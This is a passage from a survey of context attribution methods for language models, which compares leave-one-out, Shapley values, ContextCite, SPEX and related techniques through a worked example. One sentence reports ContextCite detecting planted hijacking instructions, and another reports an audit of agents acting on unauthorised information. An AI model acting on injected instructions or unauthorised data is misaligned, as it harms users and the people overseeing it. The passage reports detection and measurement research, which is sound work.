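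Another shortcut is to score whole paragraphs first, by removing each one, and then test only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. On HotpotQA, the paragraph effects and these sums had a correlation of .97. Logarithms seem to help here, judging by the *Halden* example. If a and b formed a paragraph, their separate scores would add up to about 2.4, against 2.2 for removing both. In plain probabilities the figures would be much further apart, at 1.21 and .83.

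Using a small model in place of a large one for scoring saves the most computation. The large model writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family calculates how probable that answer is with each sentence missing. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at .94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached .88. A more careful version uses the small model only to discard low-scoring sentences, and the large model then scores the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

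Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, or about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues tested them on SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They describe the results as more faithful than those of earlier fast methods, meaning closer to the large model's full leave-one-out scores. That comparison doesn't show whether the full scores are themselves faithful to the model's reasoning.

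These shortcuts also weaken the original argument for removal. After discarding most paragraphs, AttriBoT removes sentences from a shortened passage, which isn't the text the model answered from. When it uses a stand-in, it also tests a model that didn't produce the answer. Such a substitution isn't always safe. Carter and colleagues found that a set of words sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for another that performed about as well on the same beer reviews. But those two networks had different designs, and the high correlations in *AttriBoT* are good evidence that models from one family are more alike.

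More recently, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied how few model calls could be enough in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They replaced deletion with a setting for each token (a word or piece of a word) that runs from 0, where the token has its normal influence on the model, to 1, where it has none. Leave-one-out then means getting the model's output with one token set to 1 and all the others set to 0.

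Their algorithm predicts these outputs from how the model responds to very small turns of the dials. A single backward pass through the model, the calculation that developers use in training, gives the slope for every dial. Slopes alone would be accurate only if the output changed in a straight line, so the algorithm also needs higher-order terms, which describe curvature and the joint effects of several dials. There are about n² of these terms at the second order and n³ at the third, far too many to calculate, so the algorithm estimates them by turning many dials together in random proportions. It makes an exact calculation for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

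This works if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call stability. Roughly, for every number B,

total size of the terms of order r ≤ α(B) / B^r

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. They prove that the number of calls needed to estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε is then, up to a constant factor,

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

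With ε at .01, this is about 215 times the constant. The formula doesn't depend on the prompt's length, so a long book would need no more calls than a long article. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Each of these calls takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the method needs access to the model's internals. Turning a dial to 1 also differs slightly from deleting a token, because it hides the token but leaves a gap in its place. The experiment was small, with a 1-billion-parameter model answering a question about a colour-changing coating from 12 short news items, only one of which was relevant. The higher-order terms shrank as the theory requires, at least over the four orders measured. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that with only 12 items, removing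 each one in turn may be quicker.

### How often the top sentence matches human marks

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (November 2026) report a large comparison that includes leave-one-out. The models choose from a fixed list of answers in a single pass, without writing any text. Some are ordinary language models prompted to choose an option, such as Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, and others had extra training for the purpose. The 3,279 questions come from seven datasets that cover contracts, financial reports, clinical trials, scientific claims, government guidance, HotpotQA and general reading passages. People had marked the supporting text in each dataset. The typical document has 36 units, mostly sentences and table rows, and on average 2.4 of them count as marked.

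Cheng and colleagues' own method, also named Jevidence, learns from leave-one-out but doesn't run it on each new question. They calculated leave-one-out scores for 44,747 training questions and fitted a simple formula that predicts these scores from the model's attention weights, which the model produces anyway as it answers. The formula adds only 2–7% to the time the model takes to answer a new question. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked unit was one that people had marked. ContextCite estimates each unit's effect from 128 runs with random parts of the document missing. Jeff-1.1-Large is Gemma-4-31B-it after extra training.

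| Method | Gemma-4-31B-it | Jeff-1.1-Large | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 62.9% | 78.4% | 73.2% |
| ContextCite | 79.2% | 86.4% | 81.2% |
| Jevidence | 88.9% | 90.3% | 77.9% |
| Word overlap with the question | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Random choice | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Leave-one-out does far better than chance but scores below both other methods on all three models. Its score varies considerably with the model, and extra training of the model raised it by more than 15 points without any change to the method. The score also varies with the material, and on Gemma-4-31B-it it ranged from 38.5% for the clinical trials to 75.7% for the financial reports.

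Jevidence learned only from leave-one-out scores, yet it surprisingly beat them by 26 points on the same model. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues grouped the questions by what happened when they removed the marked text. On questions where removing a single marked unit lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least .05, leave-one-out trailed Jevidence by only 4.6 points on Gemma-4-31B-it and 1.2 on Jeff-1.1-Large. On all other questions, it trailed by 34 to 42 points on Gemma and 20 to 30 on Jeff.

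Those other questions are of three kinds, which don't all count equally against leave-one-out. For some, the probability fell only when all the marked units were removed together. The model was relying on that text, but removing one unit at a time failed to show it. For others, unmarked parts of the document also contained the evidence, so the model could still answer without the marked text. This is also a real weakness of leave-one-out, because the model may have used either source.

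The model could answer most of the remaining questions without the document. For these questions, a score near zero may be accurate even if the sentence states the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) warn in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that such a score can make a supporting passage look irrelevant.

Cheng and colleagues explicitly want evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. One of their tests shows how much relevance and influence can differ. They asked models whether a proposed figure correctly answered a question about a financial report. The figure was sometimes right, sometimes wrong, and sometimes just the letter x. Jevidence found the marked rows about equally often in all three cases, while leave-one-out did noticeably worse with a wrong figure or an x. Leave-one-out's result is a failure for someone who wants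 to look up the relevant row. But a model hardly needs to read a financial report to reject "x", so a faithful method might well find that no row mattered much.

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a match with human marks doesn't prove what a model used, and their warning applies to the whole table. Carter and colleagues had tested this directly on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about aroma. When their network was given only those sentences, it often no longer reached its original decision, because it had based many decisions on other parts of the review.

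The benchmark also does not compare removing with adding. The nine methods it compares with Jevidence include leave-one-out and three that remove random groups of units, but none that uses greedy insertion. Insertion might not do badly on the main measure, which requires only that the top-ranked unit be one that people marked. If people had marked both a and b in *Halden*, a method that found b but missed the bridge sentence would score a hit.

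## The case for testing combinations of sentences

Greedy insertion gives the bridge sentence in *Halden*, sentence a, a score of .00 at its first step, and leave-one-out gives it .43. Both figures are right, and other sets of sentences give values in between. Sentence a adds .10 to a passage that contains only b, and .05 to one that contains only d. Some researchers conclude that neither the empty passage nor the full one deserves special treatment. A sentence's effect depends on which other sentences are in the passage, so we have to test it in many different sets.

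Erasing sentences from the full passage makes sense if we want to know what deleting a would have done to this answer, because the full passage is what the model read. It doesn't help much if we want to know why a matters. To trace most of a's .43 to the distractor, we needed the value for b alone, which leave-one-out never computes.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a sentence over every possible order of the sentences. Three sentences have six possible orders. The table shows how much adding each sentence to the ones before it changes the probability of "Norway".

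| Order of arrival | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | .00 | +.75 | −.02 |
| a, d, b | .00 | +.78 | −.05 |
| b, a, d | +.10 | +.65 | −.02 |
| b, d, a | +.43 | +.65 | −.35 |
| d, a, b | +.05 | +.78 | −.10 |
| d, b, a | +.43 | +.40 | −.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +.168 | +.668 | −.107 |

Apart from rounding, the averages sum to .73, the whole rise from the empty passage to the full one. For n sentences, the same calculation is

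Shapley value of i = the sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of sentences in S. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in S come before i.

The bridge sentence now gets a clearly positive score. The distractor's score is much lower than the −.02 from leave-one-out, mainly because of the order b, d, a, in which d is added before a, the sentence that shows whose birthplace matters.

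Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, point out that v measures sufficiency, so a sentence's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to a random set makes the set more sufficient. They would rather report the particular sets that are sufficient than combine them into one number. The two-key examples from earlier support this preference. If either of two keys opens a door, the key added first gets all the credit. If a deposit box needs both keys, the key added last gets it. Each key has a Shapley value of .5 in both cases, so the scores don't show whether two sentences are alternatives or are needed together.

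Exact Shapley values also need all 2^n values of v. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates them for whole retrieved documents, which is feasible only when there are few documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids rerunning the model on every set by having a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. It then calculates the Shapley values from these ratings. On HotpotQA, the results matched the correct sources better than a full Shapley calculation did. However, the ratings measure whether a source supports the answer, and a model may have produced the answer without using that source.

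Generated text can vary from run to run, which further complicates methods that use it. *llmSHAP* (2025) finds that storing and reusing one result per set of sentences preserves the Shapley guarantees but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, but the scores may no longer sum to the right total.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, replaced the full table of values with a formula fitted to a small random sample. Their method works as follows:

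1. Make a number of random versions of the passage, often 32, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal probability.
2. Calculate the probability of the original answer for each version.
3. Fit a formula that gives every sentence one weight, and use the weights as scores.

The formula is

log[v(S) / (1 − v(S))] ≈ w₀ + the sum of the weights wᵢ of the sentences in S

The left side is the logit of the probability. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, a logit can take any value, so it is easier to approximate by adding weights. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works well if the answer depends on only a few sentences. If k of the n sentences matter, the number of random versions needed grows roughly as k × log(n). For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough to score 98 sentences,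 two of which had most of the effect on the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia articles, on HotpotQA and on news summaries, using the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five sentences with the highest scores and measured how much less probable the response became. With 32 versions of the text, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and two other methods. Leave-one-out by definition finds the single sentence whose removal lowers the probability most, so ContextCite can beat it only when several sentences are removed. In another test, they planted instructions in the text to hijack the model, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

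One HotpotQA example scored with ContextCite asks for an artist who released a solo album in 2011 and had worked with the band King Crimson. Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson. ContextCite gave its highest score, 7.96, to the sentence with the album's release date, then 5.17 to the sentence about working with King Crimson and 4.88 to the one that names the album as Wilson's. It therefore identified all three sentences needed to reach the answer. But the model had replied in a full sentence that mentioned King Crimson, the album and the year, and ContextCite scored all of it. Because each source had supplied some of those words, this was an easier test than scoring an answer of only "Steven Wilson".

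### What one weight per sentence can't express

We can fit the same formula to all eight *Halden* values, without the penalty. The weights are 3.49 for b, 1.06 for a and −.81 for d, so the fit gets the order right, and it accounts for 93% of the variation in the logits. Its largest error is for b and d together, where it predicts a probability of .71 and the true value is .50. Those two sentences produce a tie, and the main effect of a is to break it. The formula can't represent that effect because it gives a the same weight whether or not there is a tie.

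The two-key examples cause the same problem here as for Shapley values. A straight-line fit to the outcomes gives each key a weight of .5 whether either key is enough or both are required, and only the constant w₀ differs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear form to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest checking the formula's predictions on a few random versions that it wasn't fitted to. This is sensible, but a fit as good as the one for *Halden* would probably pass.

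Long chains of reasoning are also hard to test with random samples. If an answer needs five sentences together, a random version of the passage keeps all five only once in 32 times on average. A sample of 32 might contain one such version, or none. Averaging over many sets of sentences avoids the bias of a single starting point, but most of those sets may lack a sentence that the reasoning needs.

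### Scores for groups of sentences

The obvious remedy is to score groups as well as single sentences. For a and b, the interaction is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each separately:

v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅) = .95 − .20 − .85 + .20 = .10

If d is already in the passage, the same calculation gives

v(a, b, d) − v(a, d) − v(b, d) + v(d) = .93 − .15 − .50 + .10 = .38

So the two sentences of the chain help each other much more when there is a distractor to rule out. The difference of .28 is a three-way interaction, and the Shapley interaction index for a and b is .24, the average of the two situations. For the two keys, the interaction is +1 when the box needs both and −1 when either opens the door, a distinction that separate scores for each key don't show. A negative interaction can mean that two sentences compete rather than repeat each other. Sentences b and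 d compete when a is absent, and their interaction is then −.25.

The number of groups grows quickly. A passage of 128 sentences has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three. Older methods calculated a score for each group and could handle only about 20 inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, got much further by assuming that only a few groups matter. They rewrite the table of values as

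v(S) = the sum, over every group T, of (−1)^(number of sentences that S and T share) × F(T)

Each F(T) measures how strongly the answer depends on the group T as a unit, and most are close to zero. To find the large ones, SPEX deletes sentences in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. With these patterns, an important group changes the model's outputs in a recognisable way, and a decoder uses those changes to identify the sentences in the group.

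On HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and treated each sentence as a unit. They judged methods mainly by how well they predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random deletions. Across HotpotQA and two other datasets, their method, SPEX, predicted outputs up to about 20% better than methods that give each input a single score. It also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked than other interaction methods did. In one passage of 128 sentences, the three marked sentences formed the strongest three-way interaction.

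Another of their examples better shows what group scores can add. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. Shapley-based scores for single words attributed the errors mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which together evoke the familiar version of the puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overlearned that version.

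Tens of thousands of model calls per answer are too many for most uses. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They had observed in two other tasks, classifying reviews and matching images to captions, that when a large group mattered, the smaller groups inside it usually mattered too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on random deletions and reads the interactions off the trees. On HotpotQA passages of 64 to 128 sentences, it identified more influential sentences than a LASSO fit with one weight per sentence, while the original SPEX did not outperform LASSO with the same number of model calls.

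That budget was still 8n × log₂(n) calls, or 3,072 for the shortest passages and 7,168 for the longest, compared with ContextCite's 32. Butler and colleagues also concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores. And if the trees fit the model badly, the groups they identify may have little to do with the model's reasoning.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. Like ProxySPEX, it uses trees, but it can also estimate their errors and add a correction. The correction reliably improves scores for single inputs, but it can make scores for larger groups worse because its possible error grows rapidly with group size. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, and a ten-paragraph HotpotQA passage usually has more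 sentences than that.

Interactions can also reveal influence that scores for single items miss. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) measured how far AI agents' actions depended on information they weren't authorised to use. An outdated credit number, for instance, may have little effect until a genuine order record appears beside it. Across 5,400 cases, the share of influence that came from unauthorised information averaged .149 with scores for single items and .345 with interactions of up to three items. Part of that increase may be arithmetic, because the measure counts a group as unauthorised if any of its members is, which is more likely for a group of three than for one item.

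### Spending fewer calls

Other researchers keep one score per sentence and try to choose the test passages more cleverly. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) treats sentences like slot machines with unknown payouts. After each model call, its method, CAMAB, updates its estimate of every sentence's weight. It then draws a plausible set of weights from these estimates and tests the passage containing only the sentences with positive weights.

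With 40 calls per question on HotpotQA, removing CAMAB's top sentence lowered the average log-probability of the response by .521, against .475 for a Shapley-based method and .429 for ContextCite. In 78% of 200 questions, CAMAB's top sentence was one that people had marked, compared with 68% for the Shapley-based method. CAMAB needs fewer calls because it concentrates on sentences that seem to help. In *Halden*, it would presumably soon leave d out of most of its tests, and so would rarely test the situation in which a matters most.

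Multi-level methods start with paragraphs or documents and look inside only the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) calculates Shapley values for passages, then sentences, then words. Together with faster text generation, this reduced the time for one explanation from 20.3 hours to 1.1 hours with a large model, and from 12.3 hours to 10 minutes with a smaller one. The fastest setting ignores any passage or sentence with less than 30% of the influence. In *Halden*, a has 23% of the Shapley total. If a and b were in separate documents, a 30% cut-off could discard the bridge before individual sentences were tested.

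Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) also work from large units to small ones in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. One of their methods fits a linear formula using about five to ten calls per unit. It removes only a few units at a time, so the combinations it tests are close to the full passage. They cite evidence that staying close makes the scores more accurate, but it also gives the full passage some of the special status that it does not have under the combinations view.

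### Searching from both ends

*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents RAGE, a tool that explains answers based on retrieved documents. It keeps both starting points and searches for sets of documents instead of scores. Its top-down search starts with all the documents and looks for the smallest set whose removal changes the model's answer. Its bottom-up search starts with no documents and looks for the smallest set that, when added, changes the model's answer to the answer of interest. Both searches try single documents, then pairs, then larger sets, up to a limit on the number of tests. Within each size, they start with the documents that seem most relevant.

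Unlike greedy insertion, the bottom-up search can find two passages that have no effect separately, because it tests them as a pair. In one demonstration, a user asks how often Novak Djokovic won a player-of-the-year award from 2010 to 2019. Each of ten documents names one year's winner. The model correctly answers five, and RAGE cites the five documents for the years Djokovic won. A bottom-up search might have to test 385 smaller sets of documents before reaching a set of five. A top-down search could stop much earlier, since removing any one of the five cited documents would probably change the count.

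In *Halden*, keeping b alone is enough for "Norway", and removing b alone is enough to lose it. A search that stops at the first success could therefore return only b, both when adding sentences and when removing them, and miss a. Rorseth and colleagues demonstrate RAGE on three examples and don't measure how often its sets are right. One example also shows that the answer can depend on the order of the documents as well as on which ones are included. When asked for the best tennis player, the model answered Roger Federer, but it answered Djokovic when the first document was moved to second place.

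### Enough, whatever else the model sees

At a threshold of .8, sentence b is sufficient by itself, but adding d lowers the probability of "Norway" from .85 to .50. An explanation that one more sentence from the same passage can overturn isn't very secure, so we might require more. A set S is robustly sufficient if

v(T) ≥ .8 for every set T that contains all of S

Sentence b fails this test. Sentences a and b pass together, with .95 on their own and .93 when d is added. No smaller set passes, so {a, b} is the only minimal robustly sufficient set, and it includes the bridge sentence.

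This definition adapts an idea from logic-based work on explanation. In that work, an answer to "Why this prediction?" is a smallest set of input features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. An answer to "Why not another?" is a smallest set of features that could change the prediction if they were free to vary. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021) proved in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* that the two kinds of explanation are connected. As *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) states, each explanation of one kind is a minimal hitting set of all those of the other kind. This means that it contains at least one feature from every explanation of the other kind, and would no longer do so if any of its features were dropped.

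For sentences, which are either present or absent, the result connects robustly sufficient sets with removals. A removal is answer-changing if it takes the full passage below .8. Removing a from *Halden* leaves .50, removing b leaves .15, and removing d leaves .95. The minimal answer-changing removals are therefore {a} and {b}. The smallest set that contains a sentence from each is {a, b}, the same set as before.

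If a set S shares no sentence with some answer-changing removal, we can make that removal and keep all of S. The answer still changes, so S isn't robustly sufficient. If S shares a sentence with every minimal answer-changing removal, no deletion that keeps all of S can change the answer. The connection also holds in reverse. For a door that either key opens, each key is robustly sufficient, and the only minimal answer-changing removal takes both. For the deposit box, the only robustly sufficient set is both keys, and removing either one changes the answer.

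Leave-one-out is more useful than its scores suggest, because any sentence whose removal takes the answer below the threshold must be in every robustly sufficient set. In *Halden*, its four calls are enough to identify all of those sets, because the only sets that contain both a and b are the full passage and the passage without d, and leave-one-out tests both. Greedy insertion with a threshold of .8 stops at b, so it never tests the combination that shows b is not robustly sufficient.

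The result still depends on the threshold. At .5, b alone is robustly sufficient, since the tie with d just reaches the required probability. At .94, no set qualifies, because even the full passage falls below the threshold.

### Too many sets to check

Someone without access to the model's internals has to test 2^(n − k) sets to confirm that k sentences in a passage of n are robustly sufficient. For a and b in *Halden*, that is two sets. For two sentences in a passage of 40, it is about 275 billion, which would take almost nine years at a thousand model calls per second. The duality offers another route, but finding every minimal answer-changing removal can take just as much work. The next step, finding the smallest hitting set, is also hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often manage it, and that this can be faster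 than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

Logic-based methods avoid testing every set of sentences by reasoning about the model mathematically. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes one such method, which requires writing the model as a set of constraints that a solver can process. This suits small classifiers far better than language models with billions of parameters.

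The practical alternative is to sample. Watson and colleagues replace the guarantee with two probabilities. The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases containing a set in which the model gives the answer. The probability of necessity is the share of cases with the answer that contain the set. They compare these to precision and recall, the usual measures of how accurate and how complete a search is. If all eight *Halden* passages are equally likely and .8 counts as giving the answer, the results are:

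| Set | Probability of sufficiency | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| b | 3/4 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 2/3 |

A user who accepts a probability of sufficiency of .7 would choose b, because it is smaller. This choice again omits the bridge sentence, this time because the failure with d counts as only one case in four. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that a version of the duality still holds when the guarantee is only probable. In that version, the counterpart to an answer-changing removal is a set of features whose change alters the prediction with a probability above a chosen threshold.

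Sampling also can't rule out rare failures. Suppose someone tests two sentences from a 40-sentence passage with 100 random sets of the other 38, and the model's answer never changes. At the 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be almost 3%, or about 8 billion of the 275 billion possible sets. A failure that requires ten particular sentences to be missing would occur in only about one random set in a thousand.

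## The case against trusting partial passages

Every method described so far removes sentences from the passage, runs the model on what remains, and treats the result as evidence of how the model handled the full passage. Of the eight *Halden* values, only the .93 comes from the full passage. A sceptic can accept all eight values and still doubt that the other seven explain the .93. For instance, the passage doesn't answer the question without sentence a, so the .50 obtained without it may show only how this model behaves when a question has no answer.

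Deleting a planted sentence still shows whether the answer depended on it, even if the shortened text looks odd. But a change in the answer may not show that the model was using the sentence as evidence.

### Texts unlike those in training

A model trained only on complete texts has never seen one with most of its words removed. Researchers call such a text off-distribution, and many had complained that when a model does worse on one, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this complaint too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because removing the words changed its output, even if a different model trained on incomplete texts might have responded differently.

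Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. They imagine a model that learns from a dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain how the model classified a word, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text, and measures how the output changes. But the dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the model's response to one depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting parameters.

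Suppose the model rates "good" as positive with probability .95 and the mask token as positive with probability .50. "Good" then scores .45, the difference. A second model, trained from another random start, might give the mask token .90, and "good" would then score .05, although both models learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, meaning that they convey something other than what people expect.

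The size of the problem depends partly on how the text is removed. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with mask tokens, setting their internal representations to zero, blocking the model's attention to them, and averaging over substitutes that another model suggests. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two classification tasks and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was less foreign to the model. Blocking attention and using mask tokens worked best. Plain deletion was up to 4.7 points worse with RoBERTa on film reviews, and averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

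That ranking doesn't hold for chat models, which are trained to predict the next word, not on mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted an altered film review as off-distribution if it was more surprising to the model than 99% of the original reviews. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, 93–99% of reviews altered with mask tokens were off-distribution, compared with 20–81% of those altered by deletion, depending on which method had chosen the words to delete. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, the figure was at most 3% for every kind of removal.

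Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh recommend having a second model rewrite the chosen words so that the text stays fluent but the first model's answer changes. In *Halden*, this might mean changing "Norway" to "Denmark" in sentence b. The passage still reads normally, but this tests something different, because the new sentence is evidence for a new answer.

Hase and colleagues propose making partial texts familiar to the model during training. They paired every training text with a copy that had the same label but only 5–50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words. It also nearly erased the differences between ways of removing words. Vafa and colleagues independently developed an equivalent fix.

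### Better scores for the wrong reason

Hase and colleagues also searched for the selections of words that score best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their most successful method, Parallel Local Search, starts from a random selection, tries a neighbouring one and keeps it only if the score improves. It runs ten of these searches in parallel. With a budget of about 1,000 passes through the model, it beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. It was also the only method that consistently beat trying selections at random. LIME scored worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

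The scores often got worse after the models were trained on partial texts. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best comprehensiveness score fell from 72.8 to 47.8. Hase and colleagues infer that high scores are easier to achieve on unfamiliar inputs, where a search can find words whose removal makes the model's confidence extreme. The drop on BoolQ may have a less troubling explanation, since a model trained on passages with missing words should be less affected when words are removed.

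That explanation doesn't work for SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Before the extra training, the search found small selections that kept all of the model's confidence. Afterwards, the best selections lost 14 points. Training on fragments should have made fragments work better, so the original confidence was probably a quirk that the search had exploited. Sufficiency changed little on the other datasets, so this doesn't happen everywhere.

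### Confident answers to meaningless questions

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that models often stay confident when a text stops making sense, which makes fragments more of a problem. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. On SQuAD, they shortened the question and left the passage intact. The procedure reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from .78 to .91.

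With a wider search for short reduced questions, the average SQuAD question shrank to 2.27 words. Feng and colleagues tested people on 200 examples from each of their three tasks. On SQuAD, people's answers scored 80.6 for overlap with the correct answer when they saw the original questions and 31.7 when they saw the reduced ones. Other participants compared each reduced question with one shortened at random to the same length, and preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

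Another of their questions was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" According to the passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. As in *Halden*, there are two candidates, and one piece of information decides between them. Input reduction removed that piece, the word "Broncos", first. The model kept answering "Stanford University" with a confidence of about .9 until only "did practice Super" remained.

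Feng and colleagues blame the model for giving no weight to a word that the question depends on. In their view, leave-one-out would be correct not to highlight it. But the model may have used "Broncos" when the word was there, and guessed the same answer by chance when it was gone. Deleting the word can't distinguish these two accounts, but changing it to "Panthers" could, because a model that used the name should then switch its answer to San Jose State.

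A stepwise search is especially vulnerable because each choice depends on how the model responded to the previous fragment. In a question about which company won free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after Feng and colleagues removed "QuickBooks", which had been the least important. Carter and colleagues use a similar sequence of removals to find their sufficient input subsets.

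Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being sure of the right answers to real questions and doesn't teach it to be unsure about nonsense. Their remedy is further training that maximises

the sum of log P(correct answer | full input) + λ × the sum of the entropy of the model's answers to reduced inputs

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, and λ sets how much weight entropy gets in training. After this training, the average reduced SQuAD question had 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall.

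This remedy is nearly the opposite of the one from Hase and colleagues, who train a model to give a fragment the same label as the full text. Under their training, or that of Vafa and colleagues, the .85 for sentence b alone could remain. Training for uncertainty would lower it if b counted as a meaningless fragment. Someone has to decide what a good response to a fragment would be before a model's response can serve as evidence, and these two groups decided differently.

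### Hindsight

Even if a model responded sensibly to every partial passage, removing text to see what the model needs might still mislead. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that a model didn't use part of the input because that part can be removed without changing the answer. The model may have had to process that part to find out that it was dispensable.

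A small model was trained to decide whether a string of digits contains more of one digit than another. For the string 8 8 3 1 3 9 and the digits 8 and 1, the answer is yes. A search for the smallest part of the string that preserves this answer returns a single 8. But the model was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. On the question about the Broncos, the same kind of search kept only the answer, "Stanford University", discarding even the question.

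De Cao and colleagues direct this criticism at erasure, which removes as much as possible without changing the prediction. Erasure leaves a small sufficient set, as greedy insertion does, so the criticism applies equally to both. Leave-one-out does somewhat better on the digits. Removing either 8 leaves a tie and changes the answer, so both 8s get high scores. But removing the 1 changes nothing, so leave-one-out misses half of the comparison. If the string had a third 8, no single removal would change the answer.

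Their alternative, DiffMask, combines removal with a look at the model's internal states:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its internal state at each layer, or stage of processing.
2. Have a small extra network read the states up to a chosen layer and predict which words the model can do without.
3. Replace those words with a neutral vector, run the model again and compare the outputs.

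The extra network is trained on the whole dataset to mask as many words as possible while keeping the output close to the original. It therefore has to learn patterns that hold across examples, and at the early layers it has to select words to mask before the model has computed its answer. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks to one example at a time, the results again resembled those of the ordinary search.

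On the digits, DiffMask discarded nothing at the input layer and kept exactly the 8s and 1s at the next. The model for the Broncos question was a 24-layer version of BERT. DiffMask discarded "Santa Clara Marriott", another place in the passage, only after 13 to 16 layers.

In *Halden*, DiffMask would presumably keep sentence d through the early layers, because the model can't rule out Jon Ek until it has connected Mara Lind with the film. Leave-one-out gives d a score of −.02. These results are compatible, since DiffMask shows what the model had to process and leave-one-out shows what the answer depended on. But DiffMask still has the off-distribution problem, because it learns what can be removed by running the model on masked inputs.

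### Which approach is more exposed

Greedy insertion starts with an empty passage, as far as possible from the full passage the model answered from. If the passage has 40 sentences, a run that stops after adding three never shows the model more than 7.5% of the sentences, while leave-one-out always keeps 97.5%.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose with small and large deletions:

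| Points of accuracy lost | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

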